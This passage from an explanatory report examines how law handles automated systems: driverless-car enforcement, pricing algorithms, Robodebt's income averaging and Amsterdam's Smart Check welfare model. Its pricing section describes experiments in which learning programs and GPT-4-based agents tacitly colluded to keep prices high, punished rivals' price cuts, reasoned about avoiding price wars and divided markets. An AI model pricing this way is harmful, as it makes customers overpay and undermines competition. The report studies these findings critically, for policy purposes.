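The Act counts a car as driving legally if the risk of it committing traffic offences is acceptably low, even if it is not zero. If a car does commit an offence, the regulator can fine the company, suspend its authorisation or order it to correct the fault.

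The rules on candour are tougher than California's notice. A self-driving entity or licensed operator can commit a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it was required to provide. The offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured in a related incident, and senior managers can also be prosecuted. These offences address conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragging. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to establish what happened rather than to assign blame, much as the NTSB does in America.

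### Treaties and Washington

Germany and Britain both belong to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats an automated driving system as satisfying this requirement if the system meets the relevant technical rules and the vehicle obeys the country's law on how it may operate. The exception applies only in the country whose rules are met, so German approval does not entitle a driverless car to cross into France.

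UN rules on vehicle construction come closer to a common standard, because many countries accept one another's approvals under them. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, at first up to 60 km/h and later up to 130 km/h. In January 2026 negotiators finished drafting broader rules for automated driving and sent them to the UN's vehicle forum for its June session. The draft centres on a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use.

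The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles without government approval. NHTSA regulates how companies build vehicles and can press for recalls, while the states regulate how people drive them. A driverless car blurs that division because its software is part of the vehicle and also drives it. California's notice treats the software as a driver, although the same software can also be recalled as a vehicle part.

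In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the San Francisco area, proposed national rules for robotaxis in emergencies. His bill would require standard protocols, a 24-hour hotline and digital geofencing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Waymo supported it, saying minimum guidelines would give the industry and emergency services a consistent framework. San Francisco's fire chief said many of the measures already existed in the city. A national hotline rule would still help other cities if it covers staffing.

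### One ticket or a whole fleet

| | Human driver in California | Driverless car in California | Germany | Britain's main scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the driving | The driver | The company with the permit | Owner, manufacturer and technical supervisor each have duties | The self-driving entity, with a licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge |
| What can follow an offence | Fine and a point on the licence | Notice, then possible limits on the permit | Authorities can withdraw their approvals | Order to correct the fault, fine or suspension |
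| Who can decide to bend a rule | The driver | The company, through its software and staff | The technical supervisor | The company, within the safety principles |
| How the authorities find out | An officer stops the car | The company passes on the notice | Records that the vehicle must keep | Company reports and official inspectors |

When all of a company's cars share a fault, it makes sense to use a permit condition, which changes how they all drive, rather than a ticket, which changes at most one person's conduct. The DMV is also well placed to recognise a shared fault. Five illegal U-turns in five towns would look trivial to each police department, but together they could be evidence of a single software error.

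The drawback of a suspension is that it stops safe driving as well as bad driving. If California had suspended Waymo over the San Bruno U-turn, many passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, who crash more often. The state would also have closed the only commercial driverless taxi service with permission to operate there in July 2026. Companies know that no sensible regulator would do this over a U-turn, so the threat of suspension does little to deter small offences.

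Narrow conditions are a more believable threat. The DMV could forbid a fleet to make U-turns at traffic lights until the company had corrected the fault, and most passengers would hardly notice. This would deter better than a $115 fine, because the company could not pay to carry on as before, and it would give the engineers a specific fault to fix. But the regulator must understand the fault to set such a condition, and for that it needs complete data from the company. Britain's candour offences are therefore valuable even if they rarely lead to prosecution.

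Discretion is harder to replace. An officer can let a driver off with a warning after hearing that a child was sick in the back seat. Californian officers can also decide not to issue a notice, but they have nobody in the car to question and may not know why it turned. Germany's supervisor can explain a manoeuvre they authorised. Any other explanation has to come from the car's records.

### Local penalties and the objections to them

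Writing for the lobbying group of California's cities, Conklin (2026) complained in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that the new system still did not require companies to send anyone to a stranded car, so local crews might have to deal with it at taxpayers' expense.

In response, the state enacted Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and the law takes effect in July 2028. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) summarises its main duties. Companies will have to dispatch local technicians immediately after a crash or a request from emergency officials, and must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of cars that may need remote help at once. If a failure spreads across a fleet, they must tell local dispatchers where the cars are. Cities and counties can sue for civil penalties and keep the money. A company whose car blocks emergency crews for more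 than 30 minutes can face a penalty of up to $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

In August 2025 a driverless car got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer took about half an hour to get into it and move it. Senator Dave Cortese cites this case in support of his bill in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, but the delay might fall just short of the bill's threshold for a penalty. The penalty is aimed at companies that abandon a car and will do little about short delays like the one to Engine 12.

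Police organisations and firefighters backed the bill because police and fire crews end up moving the cars. Cortese, who wrote the bill, said they needed someone who could act, "not a corporate voicemail". His release wrongly gives the number of stops in the blackout as the number of stalled cars, but this error does not affect the complaint about waiting on the phone.

The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored the bill. It objected that the existing rules let companies use public streets without answering to the communities there, and SEIU 1021's *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* welcomed the prospect of local fines. The union also has an interest in the outcome, since it has campaigned alongside ride-hailing drivers, whose work robotaxis could take, and the bill's requirement for local technicians will create jobs. The Assembly committee noted that benefit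 but questioned a rule in the June version that contractors must employ at least 50 technicians, which could exclude a small tow company nearby that might reach a stranded car sooner. The bill also requires remote drivers to be in the United States, but this may not affect Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who give the cars guidance but do not steer them.

Waymo generally responds to calls for more enforcement by saying that Californian regulators already watch it closely. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected to an early draft that required one remote worker for every three vehicles and a technician on the scene within ten minutes. The staffing ratio was a poor rule because it would have required about 1,000 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, compared with Waymo's 70,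 however seldom the cars needed help. The enacted law instead refers to the number of simultaneous remote sessions, which is closer to what went wrong in the blackout, and lets the DMV set reasonable response times.

Reason also wanted the state to see how Ting's law worked before adding to it. That is a fair point, because the system had been running for three months when the governor signed the bill, and the 2028 start date leaves time to learn from it. But the state can learn much less if nobody publishes the number of notices. SB 1246 will at least require companies to report their response times every quarter and the DMV to publish summaries.

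The Assembly committee's remaining worry was that dispatchers would get too many warnings. The June version counted almost any event that could affect several cars with the same software as a fleetwide emergency, which the company had to report to dispatchers. Even a minor fault in three cars could have qualified. Dispatchers already busy with a blackout need to hear about a stalled fleet without first sorting through reports of stalled cars that aren't blocking anyone.

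## Pricing algorithms and competition law

Under competition law, sellers may charge high prices, and may charge the same prices as each other, but they may not agree to do so. Such an agreement is much harder for officials to see than a driverless car running a red light. Pricing programs can also produce a similar result without people making any agreement.

Economists call it explicit collusion when sellers agree on a price, usually in secret, and tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. In a standard model with two sellers, each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers compete, both charge about 1.47 and each earns a profit of 22 per period. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 34 on each product. If both sellers are charging the monopoly price, either could cut its price to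 about 1.66 and win enough customers to earn 41, leaving the other with 20. But if the other seller then cut its price too, and both went back to earning 22, the first would gain 7 once and then lose 12 in every later period. A seller who expects this retaliation has no reason to cut its price.

People find it hard to collude without talking. Early laboratory experiments often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four or more, according to a review quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). This difficulty is one reason the law tolerates tacit collusion. Another is that a court would struggle to write an order against it, since it can't sensibly forbid a petrol station owner to look at the prices posted across the road.

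### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues put simple learning programs in charge of the two sellers' prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only what both sellers had charged in the previous period, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, or 3,375 entries in all. After every period it corrected one entry:

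new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts relative to current profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on their tables. They started with no information about the market, could not communicate, and were not instructed to collude.

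To measure the result, the economists compared the programs' profits with the two benchmarks in a collusion index:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

In this formula, π is the actual profit per seller, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the monopoly profit. An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn the monopoly profit. If π is 31, π_N is 22 and π_M is 34, the index is 9/12, or 0.75. The programs scored between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

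High profits alone don't prove collusion, because a program that had learned badly might also charge too much. The economists therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both programs had been charging 1.78, the other typically dropped its price to about 1.54 in the following period. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it.

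The same kind of program priced fairly competitively when it could not punish a rival or had little reason to care about punishment. Programs with no memory of past prices earned only slightly more than competitive profits, and the index fell to 0.16 when future profit counted for little. This is strong evidence that the high prices were not a mistake.

### Whether real markets are too messy

The main objection is that this learning is too slow. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would take eight years, and for much of that time it would charge partly random prices that a competitor could exploit.

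The collusion was also fragile in some ways. When the economists paired each trained program with a new opponent, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old opponent. The new pairs recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to the same level. Random entry and exit by another seller pushed the index below 0.60. Both sellers also used the same type of program, which may have made coordination easier.

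Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before the learning ends, that companies can do much of the training in simulations, and that faster methods exist. These points are reasonable, but evidence from an actual market would be more convincing.

The best such evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in how a station set its prices, such as adjusting them much more often. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, because a head office's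 decision depends less on conditions at any one station.

Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose after adoption, but only at stations that had local competitors. This counts against the innocent explanation that the software predicted customers' behaviour better, because better predictions should have helped isolated stations too. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did, according to the working paper by Assad and colleagues. An increase of that size would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10 cents.

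This is what tacit collusion would look like, but the economists could not inspect the software. Some competing stations may have bought it from the same supplier, which could then have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss this possibility in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Drivers pay the same either way, but the law treats tacit collusion very differently from coordination through a supplier.

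### Language models set prices

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents running GPT-4 set the two sellers' prices. Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent received prices and its own sales from up to 100 earlier periods, along with its own notes, and then chose a price. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not say that the competitor was a machine.

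The top priority of every agent in the main experiment was to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions also told the agents not to do anything to undermine profitability, and another told them that a lower price than the competitor's would usually sell more. The economists ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first led to profits close to those of a monopolist. In February 2026 they repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. The indices for language models below are calculated from average profits in the last 50 periods.

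| Sellers' programs | Experiment | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Two Q-learning programs | Calvano and colleagues | 0.85 |
| Three Q-learning programs | Calvano and colleagues | 0.64 |
| Four Q-learning programs | Calvano and colleagues | 0.56 |
| Two GPT-4 agents told not to undermine profitability | Fish and colleagues | Close to 1 |
| Two GPT-4 agents told that lower prices sell more | Fish and colleagues | 0.55 |
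| Two GPT-4 agents told that lower prices sell more and that earlier profit is better | Fish and colleagues | 0.52 |
| Two GPT-5.2 agents told not to undermine profitability | Fish and colleagues | 0.43 |

GPT-5.2 still charged too much, but considerably less than GPT-4 had with the same instructions. One newer model is not enough to show a trend. A 2025 follow-up study by the same group found that several models, including some from Anthropic and Google, tended to overcharge to varying degrees.

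The evidence that language models punish price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, a 10-cent cut by one GPT-4 agent was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next period. A response that small would do little to deter price cuts, although the economists did not force an agent to make a deep cut, whereas Calvano's group did.

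The agents' notes suggest that they also kept prices high to avoid a price war. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the economists replaced an agent's plans with a warning against price wars, its prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. The agents may therefore have avoided price cuts partly because of a threat that their competitor would barely have carried out. Customers pay too much whether or not the threat is real, but a weak threat makes the collusion less stable than the index suggests, since a seller that did undercut its competitor might face little retaliation.

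A test with mixed instructions supports the same conclusion. When one GPT-4 agent had the instructions about profitability and the other had those about selling more, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the second earned more. A manager using the profitability instructions who noticed this would have a reason to switch to the other set. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) criticizes existing studies more generally for mostly using identical or nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets. It adds that there is not much public data because companies started using language models for pricing only recently.

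Pricing algorithms can also lead firms to divide a market. In an earlier experiment described in *Institutional AI* (2026), firms run by language models sold several products and ended up doing this, again without communicating. According to Fish and colleagues, companies that have already adopted such tools include Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

### When competitors share a supplier

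Existing law works well when software only carries out a human agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers. The sellers had made an ordinary price-fixing agreement and used pricing software to keep to it.

Competitors can also break the law by coordinating through a third party, even if they never speak to each other. In 1939 the US Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had all received the same letter from the manager of a cinema chain. The letter proposed minimum ticket prices and named every recipient, and the distributors accepted the proposal. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, and the hub can be a software supplier.

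The American government's case against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, was largely about information sharing that people had arranged, rather than collusion that a program had learned. According to the Justice Department, landlords shared confidential information that the software used to set rents, including their competitors' rents. The department also alleged that the software had features that limited rent reductions, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers exchanged sensitive information.

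RealPage and the government proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina later approved it, according to WSOC-TV. The software may no longer use confidential data from competing landlords when it recommends a rent. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that the software can still use the landlord's own data and public information. RealPage can train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old, which reflects the usual one-year lease. The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

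The Justice Department's deal with RealPage does not include a fine, but renters sued separately. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements with RealPage and landlords (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states are also continuing their own claims and have told the court that the federal deal does not resolve them, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

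Using the same software as a competitor is not illegal in itself. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations.

California and New York have since passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. A company may not use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coerce anyone into adopting a price the algorithm recommends. The law also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

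New York's law covers only rented housing, but it goes further in that market. It targets software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends rents. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can break the law. The law makes no exception for public data. RealPage sued the state in November 2025, arguing that the ban violates its freedom of speech.

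European law bans "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it can cover companies that coordinate through a shared platform without agreeing to do so. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system that had sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts. It held that a court could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they had publicly distanced themselves from it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines state that a company is responsible for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee under its control.

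### When the programs learn separately

None of these rules deals well with the programs in the experiments. Two petrol stations could each build their own software, feed it the prices on each other's signs and end up charging too much. This would not count as an agreement under American law. It would probably not count as a concerted practice under European law either, because companies are allowed to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. California's definition would not apply, since the stations would not share an algorithm, and the RealPage terms would not help because the prices on the signs are public.

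Two shops that use the same language model are a harder case. They might meet California's definition, but a plaintiff would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion. The shopkeepers may not know that anything is wrong. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and the response was no. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." That warning is fair to companies that never check their software, but careful companies would still need to know what to check for.

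### What regulators could do

Calvano's group suggest that authorities could obtain companies' pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market. Investigators could then rerun the same situation with a different price, which they can't do with a human manager. The forced price cut in the Q-learning experiment is a good model for such a test. Matching a rival's lower price is normal competition, so the auditor should look for a response that goes beyond matching. In the experiment, both programs responded to some small cuts by going even lower before returning to the old high price, which is hard to explain as price matching.

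An audit would still be difficult. The auditor would need both companies' programs as they were at the time, because coordination depends so much on the particular partner. For a language model, the auditor would also need the exact instructions and version. The collusion index is less useful outside the laboratory, since nobody knows the competitive profit precisely. If an auditor estimated that profit at 28 when it was 22, an index of 0.75 would be calculated as 0.50.

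Bans on certain inputs to pricing algorithms are easier to enforce. A ban on using competitors' confidential data makes sense because companies seldom need that data to compete, and the ban would cover most of what RealPage allegedly did. A ban on using competitors' public prices would also cover companies that each run a separate pricing program, and experiments in which the programs had no memory suggest it could work. But it would also stop a shop from matching a discount next door, so customers could lose more than they gained.

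Regulators could instead set rules for the instructions that companies give to language models, but the GPT-4 results are discouraging. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profit should have made them give less weight to later retaliation, but it barely changed their prices, and their notes mentioned price wars more often. A rule would have to specify how the software behaves rather than how companies instruct it.

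The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms, such as those that reward high prices and punish low ones, whether or not anyone had agreed to use them. This would close the gap in the law where no agreement exists, but it would also expose a shopkeeper to liability for something an off-the-shelf model did without their knowledge. An order to change the software would therefore be a fairer first response than a fine.

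Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to order changes in a market where competition is seriously and persistently failing, even if no company has broken the law. Britain has had a similar system for longer. The investigations that lead to these orders are slow, and a badly chosen order can damage a whole industry. But these powers let an authority act when two petrol stations' pricing programs keep prices high without any agreement between the stations.

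## Robodebt and Amsterdam's welfare model

People on benefits have only one welfare office, so they depend heavily on its calculations being right and on having a way to challenge mistakes. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Amsterdam's Smart Check both used software to look for people who might be getting too much money. The Australian government barely evaluated Robodebt, a simple calculation, before applying it to hundreds of thousands of people. Amsterdam spent years testing Smart Check, a machine learning model, then dropped it after a pilot with nearly 1,600 applications.

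### How averaging created debts

Australian welfare recipients report their income every fortnight, and their benefit depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records show only what each employer paid them over a longer period, often a whole financial year. Before 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records and reviewed the roughly 20,000 cases a year that looked most suspicious. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer provide more detail.

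Robodebt removed most of this work. If a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given and treated the result as the recipient's actual income. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, described this method in its 2023 report, whose overview appears in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

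Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and draws benefits for the second half. They earned A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. If the employer reported only the annual total, averaging would assign them A$1,000 in all 26. Assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The system would calculate that this person was entitled to A$50 a fortnight instead of A$500. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$5,850, to which the scheme could add a 10% penalty, even though the person owes nothing.

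Income averaging can understate the debt of someone who hid their earnings, but for honest people with irregular work it mostly overstates what they owe, because it moves income into fortnights when they had none. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote about the method in 2017, recalls in Austaxpolicy that he had thought the benefits agency couldn't possibly have used it.

### Who had to prove what

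Under the old procedure, the department had to gather evidence of a debt before it asked for money. Under Robodebt, it could ask for money based on a discrepancy alone, and recipients had to show that they owed nothing, which Clarke describes as having to "prosecute their innocence".

This was hard to do because the department asked about income from as long as five years earlier, its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. It also sent letters to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. The department could therefore expect most people to get an averaged debt by default.

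Someone who responded by logging on and confirming the annual figure, which was often correct, could also get an averaged debt without warning. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not see what they needed to disprove.

The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by pursuing 866,857 discrepancies. But a discrepancy is only a reason to investigate. The commission also thought the cases officers had already reviewed probably contained most of the money, so the remaining cases were likely to yield much less. A proper evaluation of the pilots could have exposed both problems, but the department launched the scheme nationally in September 2016 without one.

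### How officials handled the legal warnings

The Social Security Act bases benefits on actual fortnightly income, so average income cannot prove a debt unless other evidence shows that the person earned the same amount every fortnight. Robodebt would have been just as unlawful if people had done the averaging by hand. Government lawyers raised the problem before the scheme began.

| Date | Advice or ruling | What the government did |
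|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers doubt that averaging is consistent with the law | Tells ministers that the law would have to change, then tells Cabinet that it would not |
| Early 2017 | An in-house lawyer supports averaging "as a last resort", citing no statute or case | Gives this advice to the Ombudsman, who is investigating the scheme |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members set aside individual debts because averaging does not prove them | Deals with those cases and continues averaging |
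| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice rejects averaging | Leaves the advice in draft and does not act on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors reach the same view about a recipient who has sued | Recalculates that recipient's debt as zero |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agrees that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | Settles the next court case and stops relying on averaging alone |

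The Ombudsman also asked for the earlier advice, and officials provided it along with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report for years when responding to critics. The Ombudsman relied on the department for information, much as regulators relied on Cruise after the San Francisco collision.

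In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled a class action in November 2020 for a further A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. Even before the second settlement, the scheme had cost a net A$565 million, according to the commission's figure, cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

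Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the number of people affected at more than 400,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it at more than 500,000. The scheme was linked to suicides, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. In 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials, but no corrupt conduct by four others, BTW Media reports.

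Officials ignored the law, and the software worked as they intended, but the royal commission also called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, in a passage quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Automation let the department send 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases officers had reviewed in a year. An officer who phoned the person in the example would soon have learned about their six months out of work.

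### Amsterdam's more careful attempt

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, when the Netherlands was learning about a scandal over childcare benefits. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that it could use such software fairly. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the result, and the Pulitzer Center republished their article as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

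Amsterdam's caseworkers check each application for benefits and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to take over the first check and flag fewer people while catching a higher share of the applications with errors. The city projected that it would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

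The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each characteristic contributed to the score. The model did not use gender, nationality or age. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

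The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which were poor training data for two reasons. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the model could learn their prejudices. More than half of the training cases were also labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. A model trained on such data will tend to flag far too many people.

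A council of benefit recipients and their advocates opposed the project. In March 2022 it called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Such a low rate is a strong objection to any search for fraud. Out of 1,000 applications, a model that catches 80% of fraudulent ones and wrongly flags only 5% of honest ones would flag 24 fraudulent applications and about 49 honest ones. About two thirds of the people it flagged would be innocent. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so a somewhat smaller share of its flags would be wrong. The city removed age from the model on the council's advice but continued the project.

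### Four measures of fairness

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares how the original model treated people with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
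| False positive rate | Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The measures gave different results because the two groups had different rates of genuine problems, at least according to the people who labelled the cases. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications in this data warranted investigation, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch applications.

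With rates that far apart, no realistic model can treat both groups equally on every measure. Suppose a model finds 60% of the problem applications in each group, and two-thirds of its flags are correct in each. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it correctly flags 282 of the 470 with problems and wrongly flags 141 of the other 530, or 27%. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it correctly flags 360 of the 600 with problems and wrongly flags 180 of the other 400, or 45%. Flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, but non-Dutch applicants without problems are much more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. A bad model can sometimes improve on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it claims that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

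The city chose the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On this measure, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. When the city ran the same test on its caseworkers, it found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

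To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases in which a non-Western applicant had warranted investigation counted for less, and cases in which one had done nothing wrong counted for more. The city did the reverse for Western applicants. This weakened the link in the training data between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and cases that warranted investigation.

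After this change, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and so did a bias against full-time parents, which the city had not tested for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women. There are too many such combinations of traits for a city to test them all.

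### What happened in the pilot

The city used the model on real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. Bias also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

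The extra investigations probably happened because the city had set the threshold too low for a population in which problems were much rarer than in the training data. Raising the threshold could have fixed this. Lighthouse Reports found the new bias harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the difference would also have been about 22%. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

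The City of Amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method, false positives fell and the bias test was inconclusive. The bias test used only 1,600 applications, so it is fair to call the result inconclusive. The claim about false positives is harder to reconcile with the journalists' finding that the model led to more investigations with the same success rate, which should mean more false positives. The city may have counted false positives after an employee had reviewed the flags, and the journalists may have counted them before that review.

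Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that it was preventing discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model. Certainty was nearly impossible to reach, since a small pilot can rule out only large biases. But the model was no better at finding problems, so the city had little reason to take the risk.

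The careful tests did not produce a fair model, but the city found this out cheaply. It spent an estimated €535,000, including a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte, and stopped within months.

### What appeals can correct

A caseworker reviewing an application can notice a figure that makes no sense and ask the applicant about it. Dutch law requires councils to adapt benefits to a person's circumstances, and in Amsterdam a second employee checks every decision, according to a 2024 draft letter from the City of Amsterdam. Appeals deal with mistakes that get past these checks. A successful appeal should correct one person's case and also show the agency that its rule is wrong.

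People who persisted in challenging their Robodebt debts often won, but the department could go on using income averaging against everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people with the same kind of debt could not learn that others had won. When a recipient went to court, the department could reduce the debt to zero and hope the case would end before a judge ruled on averaging.

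This strategy works better as the number of decisions grows. If even one in fifty of the 20,000 weekly letters had led to an appeal, the tribunal would have received 400 cases a week. Most people never appealed. Some did not receive the letter, some did not understand it, and some paid because finding old payslips was too much trouble. An agency that treats uncontested debts as correct will therefore overestimate its accuracy. Human review also needs enough staff, as Waymo found in the San Francisco blackout. The Australian department had to bring in many temporary workers to answer enquiries.

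Appeals are much less useful against the kind of bias that Amsterdam was looking for. An applicant can prove that an income figure is wrong, but can't know whether they would have been flagged if they had been a man. Detecting such bias requires an audit of many cases. The city's draft letter reports 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how staff treated people, and only four since 2020 whose description mentioned discrimination. Yet the city's statistics showed that caseworkers wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

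A right of appeal also raised benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions only slightly, according to a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*.

### The case for automation

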